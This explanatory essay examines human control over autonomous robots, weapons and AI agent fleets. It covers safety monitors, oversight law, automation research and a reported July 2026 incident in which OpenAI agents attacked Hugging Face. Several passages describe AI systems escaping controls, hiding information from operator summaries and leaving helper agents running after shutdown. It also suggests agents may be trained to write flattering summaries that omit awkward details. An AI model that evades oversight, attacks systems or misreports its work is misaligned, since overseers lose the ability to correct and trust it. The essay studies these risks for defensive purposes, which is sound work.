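Another difficulty is that a robot acts repeatedly, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that a guarantee for single outputs doesn't extend to a system that runs in a loop. It proposes limiting the number of steps so that the system has to end in one of a few final states, perhaps 32, that specialists have examined.

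The halting problem applies only to computers with unlimited memory, which no robot has. A controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, and a computer could check them all. But a controller with 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking every state of a real machine is therefore possible in principle but usually hopeless in practice, so engineers need designs simple enough for a proof to cover many states at once.

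*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even if the checker may tolerate some errors. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, but particular cases can be easy. The paper also calls a safety-critical AI system "a logical impossibility", which doesn't follow from the difficulty of the worst cases. The paper itself recommends keeping AI systems simple enough for people to verify.

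### Control with complete certainty

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. They add that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. Yampolskiy considers even a small error rate too high when human survival is at stake. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but his argument is mainly about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he expects people to face eventually.

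To illustrate the problem, he describes a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because the exercise would do them good.

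A car that makes more of the decisions can better protect passengers from their own bad orders, but it leaves them less say. Yampolskiy concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." Yet taxi passengers already rely on something like implicit control, and they usually get a good deal of both protection and respect. He accepts that a system between the extremes could be very beneficial with limited risk, so his argument shows only that nobody can guarantee complete safety and complete control together.

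Yampolskiy also describes a paradox in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey, because obeying would mean disobeying. This proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but a human servant couldn't either. A machine could reject a contradictory order and still follow sensible ones.

Perfect control is impossible in ordinary engineering too. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby explains that a regulator which detects disturbances only through the errors they cause can never remove those errors completely. A thermostat, for example, has to let a room cool slightly before it turns the heating on, but it still keeps the house warm enough for the people in it.

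A harder problem comes from the law of requisite variety. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence faces almost unlimited situations and so needs almost unlimited responses, and that limiting those responses enough to control it would leave it unable to cope. This dilemma is serious for a machine with an open-ended task. But a warehouse robot loses nothing if it can't drive at highway speed, because no situation in the warehouse calls for that.

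Yampolskiy had also answered the objection that engineers design particular programs. He accepts it in theory but expects that people who pay little attention to safety will build the first general AI. He notes that a leading AI conference may draw more than 10,000 people, of whom up to 100 attend a safety workshop. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he estimates that they have only about a 9 per cent chance of building it first, leaving a 91 per cent chance of what he calls "an arbitrary AI".

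Workshop attendance is a poor guide to what someone will build, and people who miss the workshop may still test their products. Even an AI designed without much thought for safety is one particular program, and the halting problem doesn't prove that people can't verify it, though doing so might be extremely hard.

In an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake.

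Small risks add up. With a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, people would have only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a century. But if the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, they would have about an 82 per cent chance of never losing control. Keeping control forever differs from perpetual motion, which would break a law of physics, because no known law prevents the risk from falling. Yampolskiy's best reason to doubt that it would fall is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, so people may verify a program that is no longer in use.

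*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) replies that intelligence alone would not let a machine escape quickly. The machine would also have to find a flaw in its controls, get the information and access to exploit it, and act before people could respond. Whether it could do this would depend on how people had built the system. This answers the claim that control must fail, but it doesn't show that any existing controls would hold against a superintelligence.

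### Firms and states

People can control an organisation without fully understanding every part of it. Nobody at a large airline could do every job there, and no education minister knows what each teacher did yesterday. Yet shareholders can replace the airline's directors, and voters can remove the government. Directors set budgets and targets, managers deal with most of what goes wrong, and the directors hear about some of the rest.

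But firms and states are made of people, who share the same limits and many of the same interests. A ministry acts only as fast as its officials can read and decide, which gives outsiders time to object. The officials drink the same water as everyone else, so they have reason to care if a policy would poison it. They can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper. A thousand robots might all carry out a harmful order within a second, and none of them would report it. These safeguards often fail even among people, and companies have polluted rivers for years before anyone stopped them.

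Machines may be easier to direct than employees in one respect. Yampolskiy quotes a writer named Baumann, who argues that people can choose an AI's internal structure, goals and contact with the outside world, which no employer can do with staff. This argument is convincing for a robot that follows written rules. It is less convincing for a system that learns from data, because its designers choose how to train it but may not know exactly what it has learned.

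The comparison with firms and states is good evidence that people can control things they do not fully understand, but much weaker evidence that they could control a machine that thinks faster than they do, rewrites its own program and has aims that conflict with theirs. Such a machine might choose what goes into the operator's summary and hide what matters most. It is a serious possibility that people could not control it, though nobody has proved this. That argument depends on the machine's speed, conflicting aims and ability to rewrite itself as well as on its complexity. A fleet of a million delivery robots could be far more complex than the warehouse fleet, yet its owners would have no need to let the robots rewrite their own programs.

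## What would count as human control over machines that no one steers?

A warehouse owner who lets the robots steer themselves can still set their goals, limits, permissions and exceptions. A goal is the result the owner wants, such as forty shelves at a packing station by three o'clock. A limit forbids all robots from doing something, such as driving faster than 1.5 metres a second. A permission determines who may take a particular action, so a shift manager might be allowed to close an aisle but not to raise the speed limit. An exception is a situation in which a robot has to stop and ask a person.

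If the robots can ignore these instructions, the owner has little control. Grosvenor and colleagues therefore argue that asking a model to be careful is not enough, and that control requires a check that can block an action.

### A monitor that can refuse

Engineers usually build such a check as a safety envelope, a set of limits that a monitor enforces. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody fully understands, proposes each action. The monitor, a program short enough to check separately and thoroughly, tests the proposal against the limits. If the action would break them, a fallback such as braking takes over. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, after work that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001.

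Suppose a robot is driving at 1.5 metres a second towards a pallet. It can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and its monitor checks it ten times a second.

1. The controller proposes to keep driving at the same speed.
2. The monitor works out how much room this needs. The robot would cover 0.15 metres before the next check and would then take 1.125 metres to brake (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), or 1.275 metres in all.
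3. The pallet is 1.3 metres away, so the monitor allows the action.
4. At the next check, the pallet is 1.15 metres away. The same proposal still needs 1.275 metres, so the monitor rejects it.
5. The fallback brakes, and the robot stops 2.5 centimetres short of the pallet.

A real robot would need a wider margin, but the monitor would work the same way. It acts while the fallback can still keep the robot from breaking a limit. The sum in step 2 doesn't depend on why the controller chose that route, so engineers can check it without understanding the neural network.

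The distance a robot needs to stop depends on what the engineers assume. On a wet floor that halves its braking, the robot needs 2.4 metres. If a person is walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second on a dry floor, it needs about 3.7 metres to stop before they meet. A monitor that always assumed the worst case would keep many robots parked, and the owner would be tempted to loosen the limits.

### One order, from the manager to the wheels

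The table follows an imaginary order through the warehouse with a thousand robots.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The shift manager decides that a hospital's order must leave by three o'clock. | She can choose a different goal. |
| Order | She asks for forty shelves at packing station 6 and closes aisle 12, where electricians are working. The software predicts that other orders will be twenty minutes late. | She can accept the delay, change the order or cancel it. |
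| Allocation | The software picks forty robots in under a second. | She can exclude a robot, but seldom has a reason to. |
| Routes | The software plans the routes and revises them every few seconds. | She can close another aisle, but can't approve every route in time. |
| Motion | Each robot adjusts its wheels a hundred times a second. | She can stop the robot, but can't correct its individual movements. |
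| Envelope | Each robot's monitor tests the proposed movements ten times a second. | Engineers can change the limits beforehand. |
| Exception | One robot finds a fallen box in its way, stops and asks for help. | An operator can send it another way, call a mechanic or give the job to another robot. |
| Review | The software keeps a record of what the robots did. | Managers and engineers can change the goals, limits and permissions for the next day. |

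If the job takes twenty minutes, the forty robots make about 4.8 million wheel adjustments, while the manager makes perhaps three decisions. Most of those adjustments could have been slightly different without affecting the hospital, but a different decision by the manager would have sent the shelves somewhere else.

The manager's control is weakest where she relies on the software's prediction. She accepted a twenty-minute delay to other orders, but probably had no way to check the figure. If one of those orders was for another hospital and the screen didn't show this, she chose to delay that hospital's order without knowing it.

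### What an envelope leaves out

An envelope prevents only the harms that somebody thought to specify. Suppose the robots bring shelves so quickly that the packers hurt their backs trying to keep up. No robot has driven too fast or hit anybody, so the monitors don't stop any of them. Or suppose twenty loaded robots gather on an upper floor that can bear the weight of fifteen. Each robot is within its weight limit, but the floor may still collapse. The owner can add limits on the packers' pace and on the number of robots per floor, but only after somebody foresees these problems or the harm occurs.

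The monitor also needs accurate measurements. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer pictures, which can behave differently once the leaves change colour. If the controller and the monitor use the same vision system, both may miss the same person. A second AI model may not be a good monitor either, because it may have learned from similar data and make the same mistakes.

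Some machines cannot always stop safely. A driverless car that brakes on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on. A drone that lands may come down on a road or a crowd, and a Mars lander halfway through its descent cannot wait for advice. For these machines, the fallback has to be a second controller that performs worse than the main one but is simple enough to check. This controller is much harder to build than a brake, and keeping it simple limits the emergencies it can handle.

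Other limits are hard to turn into a calculation. A monitor can check whether a weapon is inside a permitted area or has been flying for more than ten minutes. But the laws of war also require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Whether harm is disproportionate depends on what the attack is meant to achieve and who is nearby. Nobody has shown how to reduce that judgement to a test as simple as a braking distance.

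### Tracking and tracing

An envelope can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong limits, so human control requires more than keeping machines within limits. Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what the phrase means. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

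The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace what the machine does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the machine can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer. Robots that slow down when a child wanders into the warehouse are tracking a good reason to do so, even if nobody presses a button. But the robots that wear out the packers fail the tracking condition, because the packers' pain is also a reason to slow down and nothing in the system responds to it.

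The warehouse meets the tracing condition if its safety engineer understands how the robots behave and knows that she is responsible for their limits. If she leaves and her replacement has a stop button but doesn't know what the robots might do, the warehouse may fail the condition even though someone is watching. It may fail even when a person approves every action, if that person doesn't understand what they are approving.

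Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, someone must still decide whose reasons count. The owner may have a reason to speed the robots up while the packers have a reason to slow them down, and the robots can't fully satisfy both. People can also understand a machine more or less well, so the tracing condition doesn't draw a sharp line between having control and lacking it.

Courts need something easier to establish than moral understanding. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. By "AI agent" they mean any AI system, including a drone or a robot, that chooses actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its legal authority as it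 acts. An injured packer could use such a register to find out whom to sue, but the person named in it might know nothing about the robots.

### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a machine can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure itself, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. Engineers had often placed machines on a single scale from fully manual to fully automatic, where more automation meant less human control. Shneiderman instead used separate scales for automation and human control.

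As with the F-16, this works because the machine handles the details and leaves the important decisions to a person. The photographer would have less control over the timing if the camera also chose when to take the picture, and the warehouse manager would lose some control if the software decided which hospital has to wait.

Shneiderman also accepts that some devices have to act without a person at the crucial moment. An airbag, for example, would inflate too late if the driver had to approve it.

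### Deciding in January, acting in November

This may still seem too little to call control. An engineer who sets a robot's limits in January may be asleep when it encounters someone in November, and she never made a decision about that person. Anews describes the same problem in war, where the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, when, or where.

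How serious this is depends on how much the situation can change between the decision and the action. An airbag's designers decide years ahead when it should inflate, and few drivers mind, because a severe crash in ten years will call for much the same response as one today. Somebody who lays a landmine also decides years ahead, but the mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and the war may be over by the time it explodes.

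Limits on time and area help because the situation is less likely to change within them. Suppose that on average one civilian vehicle an hour drives into the area where a weapon may attack. If the weapon is active for ten minutes, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one vehicle will arrive. If it is active for a week, about 168 vehicles will arrive.

Spacecraft are an easier case than delivery robots or weapons, because the distance that prevents people from steering a probe also tends to keep bystanders out of its way. Nobody could usefully correct the DART probe in the last seconds before it hit its target asteroid, but there were no people on the asteroid to be hurt.

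People can also regain control between one action and the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating decisions does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A fleet owner who reviews the robots' limits every evening has this kind of control. But an evening review can't prevent an injury that afternoon, so it can't replace limits and a stop button where one mistake can do serious harm.

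### A stop button in Europe

A law could require a person to approve each action, give a person the power to stop the machine, or only require somebody to exercise judgement beforehand. The European Union's AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to stop the machine.

Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, which is hard to do with a drone in mid-air.

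The article requires approval only for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Even then, many robots may fall outside them. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, or if it is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Article 14 might therefore cover the software that detects people in front of a robot but not the software that assigns the robot's jobs.

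Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules a poor fit for AI agents, which are meant to work largely without people. The Act is written for systems that have clear boundaries when they go into use and fairly stable risks afterwards. That is reasonable for a robot that only carries shelves, but much less so for an agent that finds new tools and makes its own plans.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

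The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon kept this aim when it reissued the directive in January 2023, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

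The key phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase doesn't specify when the judgement must happen. A commander who studies an area, chooses a weapon and launches it could arguably meet the standard without approving any particular strike.

The 2023 directive goes beyond judgement beforehand. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that its procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area, resist enemy manipulation and allow for termination. These requirements resemble a safety envelope with a stop button. The directive also requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent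 military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the ambiguity of key terms.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. Gallego feared that a rushed update would weaken the reviews and lead to deaths from friendly fire.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a person on the loop, who can step in but doesn't have to approve actions in advance. It also calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company, including the developer, can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves.

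The Senate panel's proposed rules are more specific and would require supervision by human operators, ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The records would help investigators trace a bad strike to the people responsible. But the rules, as the Arms Control Association describes them, do not explicitly require a person to approve each attack.

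American targeting doctrine may be moving further from human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision envisages a change from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the revision concerns future systems.

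Monitoring gives people control only if somebody does it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers don't prove that they will go unmonitored.

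America's allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". There is also no agreement on which weapons such standards should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a dispute over what "autonomous weapons" means. If a weapon can choose its own targets and waits for human approval only because its owner's policy requires it, the owner could remove the person by changing the policy, without changing the machine.

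### Two more years in Geneva

An international treaty could settle some of these questions, but countries have not agreed to negotiate one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

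The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a new protocol.

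For now, the convention does not require that a person approve each attack or be able to stop an autonomous weapon. Existing humanitarian law still applies, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which mainly requires judgement beforehand.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would give legal force to part of the tracing condition, because nobody can properly understand a weapon without knowing what it is likely to do.

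## Can people who only watch still step in?

A person on the loop has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what is happening, and act before the machine does serious harm. Experiments with pilots, drivers and plant operators suggest that people often do this badly, but do better when they keep some of the work themselves.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a chemical plant or an aircraft can make its human operator more important. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The machine runs the plant under normal conditions, and the operator takes over when something unusual happens.

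The operator also gets less practice. Suppose five crews take turns in a control room, and a crew has to take over from the automatic system once every five years. Each crew then faces an emergency about once every 25 years. If engineers make the system twice as reliable, that becomes about once every 50 years, which is longer than most careers.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted that people who stop practising lose their sense of how much to adjust the controls and when. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. If the readings start to swing, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy corrections.

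A skilled operator still needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. If a tank is leaking, for example, a controller can keep the level steady by gradually opening the inlet valve. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it falls.

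Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, then ask a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Some of Bainbridge's evidence came from experiments and some from anecdotes. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them, but it probably also kept them in practice. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills.

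### Half an hour of attention

According to Bainbridge, it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The research behind this claim goes back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour but still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong for Mackworth's task. But his double steps came many times an hour, whereas an operator may wait months for a good autopilot to fail.

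Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms for monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them.

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem. A meta-analysis of 32 studies averaged drivers' ratings of their own workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 44 when they drove by hand, 39 when the car controlled its speed and its distance from the car in front, and 23 when it also steered. Drivers of the most automated cars therefore have spare attention, and may turn it to their phones.

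However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but some found that supervising the car was about as much work as driving it.

Drivers in simulators typically take two or three seconds to brake or steer after an urgent warning, and some take much longer. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 90 metres in three seconds. A driver who has grabbed the wheel may also need more time to understand what is happening on the road. These times apply only when the car gives a warning, which it won't do if it doesn't detect its own mistake.

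### After the machine fails

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. Those with low situation awareness then took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

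*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a similar experiment, in which thirty people did a simulated control task with different amounts of help from a machine. While everything worked, people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions. But after a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

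The amount of automation matters too. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, compared three aids for a supervisory task. All three improved performance while the aids were working, but people had trouble returning to manual control only after using the most automated one.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments of this kind. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. As automation increased, performance in normal operation rose (0.51), but situation awareness fell (−0.29), and so did performance after people had to take over (−0.34). The harm was most likely when machines chose actions as well as analysing information, as the routing software in a robot fleet does.

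In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone but students, and those four show no consistent pattern. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator. Their situation awareness rose as the simulator automated more of their procedures.

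This is a good reason not to apply numbers from student experiments directly to a control room, but it is weaker evidence that professionals avoid the problem. The meta-analysis counted a difference between conditions only if it was statistically significant, so an experiment with few participants could score zero even if automation had a real effect. Experience may not protect people. In a simulation of spacecraft docking with 15 novices and 12 experts, automation improved the novices' performance and awareness but may have made the experts' worse.

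### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit of the Airbus A330. At about 2:10 a.m. Greenwich time, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet in the dark, though the engines and controls still worked.

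One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots have to push the nose down to recover from a stall, but this co-pilot mostly kept pulling back. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Correct airspeed readings had returned within about a minute of the first fault.

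The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out what was happening from confusing signs. The aircraft was moving forward so slowly that its computers rejected the airspeed readings as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

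The BEA, which investigates air accidents in France, concluded in 2012 that the crew had never identified the stall. It also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Bainbridge had described something close to this 26 years before the accident. The autopilot flew the easy part of the journey, then without warning left the pilots a rare and difficult problem they had not practised.

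According to Sienicki and Sienicki, overseers can control a machine only if they have evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and some way to change what happens. The crew of flight 447 lacked evidence they could make sense of. They had full authority, an aircraft that responded to the controls and far more time than a driver gets, although they had to act well before the end to recover.

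People who supervise machines can fail badly in rare cases even when the machines make travel safer overall. Flying became much safer over the decades in which autopilots took over more of it. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the accident doesn't show that the aircraft would have been safer without an autopilot.

### When the machine is better than its checker

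Many overseers never have to take the controls and only approve or reject what a machine suggests. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, the AI system gave advice and a person made the final decision.

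Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and machines together scored, on average, 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.39 to 0.07 below). The standard deviation is a measure of how widely results are spread.

The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI system by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the system, but where the system was better, letting a person decide lowered performance by 0.54 compared with leaving the system alone.

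In one of the experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, and the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time. The same system was also right 73 per cent of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

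Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, therefore explains only part of the problem. If people had accepted every answer about the hotel reviews, they would have scored 73 per cent. They lost four points by overruling the system at the wrong times.

Researchers published these experiments between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Giving a person the final say probably now lowers average accuracy in more tasks. The results varied widely between experiments, though, and came from tasks that people and AI systems could each do alone. Combinations of people and AI also did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when people were creating something such as text or pictures than when they were choosing from fixed options.

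Average accuracy is also the wrong measure if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the software in a warehouse makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A checker catches 80 of those but also overrules one in 200 of the correct decisions, or about 500. The number of mistakes has risen from 100 to about 520. But if each software mistake would have injured someone, and each of the checker's mistakes only stops a robot for a minute, she has prevented 80 injuries and lost about eight hours of robot time.

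A checker like this is well worth having, even though she is far less accurate than the software, but only if she catches most of the dangerous mistakes. Research on vigilance gives reason to doubt that she would if only one decision in a thousand were a dangerous mistake.

### More agents than anyone can watch

The closest thing today to a fleet of thousands of robots is a fleet of software agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task in many steps, such as changing a company's code or ordering supplies. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent without building any hardware.

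A thousand agents that each act every ten seconds take 360,000 actions an hour. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take 3,000 people working without a pause. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They explain that reviewers who face too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. Saturation can go unnoticed for a long time, because a reflexive approval does no harm until an agent asks for something dangerous.

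*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" among people who use agents. The user is often also the overseer, and so wants the job finished but has to look for reasons to stop it. Some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent does something that isn't in the plan or makes an error the tests don't cover.

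Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents lose the skill and critical habits they need to supervise those agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details.

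The argument is plausible and extends Bainbridge's to a new kind of machine. But much of the evidence comes from people's own reports, or from studies of people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays. It is stronger evidence that relying on AI can weaken skills than that overseeing agents weakens them, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to follow a long plan while the agent carries it out.

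The people overseeing a large fleet can fall days behind it, as happened in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and employs two of the three people who wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

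OpenAI therefore did not connect the attack with its agents until nine days after it began, a week after it had ended. The people who could have stopped the agents did not know they needed to, so a faster stop button would not have helped. Wiener had warned that people with an off switch might not know when they needed to use it.

Even an overseer who notices a problem in time may not be able to stop every agent. Some agents can start helpers, which may carry on unseen after somebody shuts down the first agent. Reid and colleagues propose that a shutdown order should pass down to every helper, and that each helper should switch itself off after a set time in case the order never arrives.

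### Practice and a share of the work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Airlines use simulators heavily, and American airline pilots now have to practise recovering from full stalls in them. It is hard to tell how many accidents this training has prevented, because such accidents were already rare.

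A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training. Practice also helps only with tasks that people can do, so no amount of it would let a pilot balance an F-16 by hand.

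Some experimental evidence supports leaving people part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots who had to track, monitor and aim at targets in the same session. In one version, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In another, the pilot made the final decision to release it. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster in the separate monitoring task than pilots who had handed over the whole targeting task.

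Automation can also be set to come on only when the operator needs it. In a military experiment, some people had a target-recognition aid all the time, and others had it only when they were missing too many changes on the display. Both groups noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and found the work easier than people who had no aid. So automation doesn't always make people less aware, and it may improve the awareness of people who were overloaded without it.

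For software agents, Reid and colleagues similarly propose setting aside a share of the decisions for people to make themselves. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do their underlying job regularly without AI, and to record their own opinion before they see the agent's. Both groups base these ideas on research into other kinds of automation, and neither tested them on people who supervise many agents.

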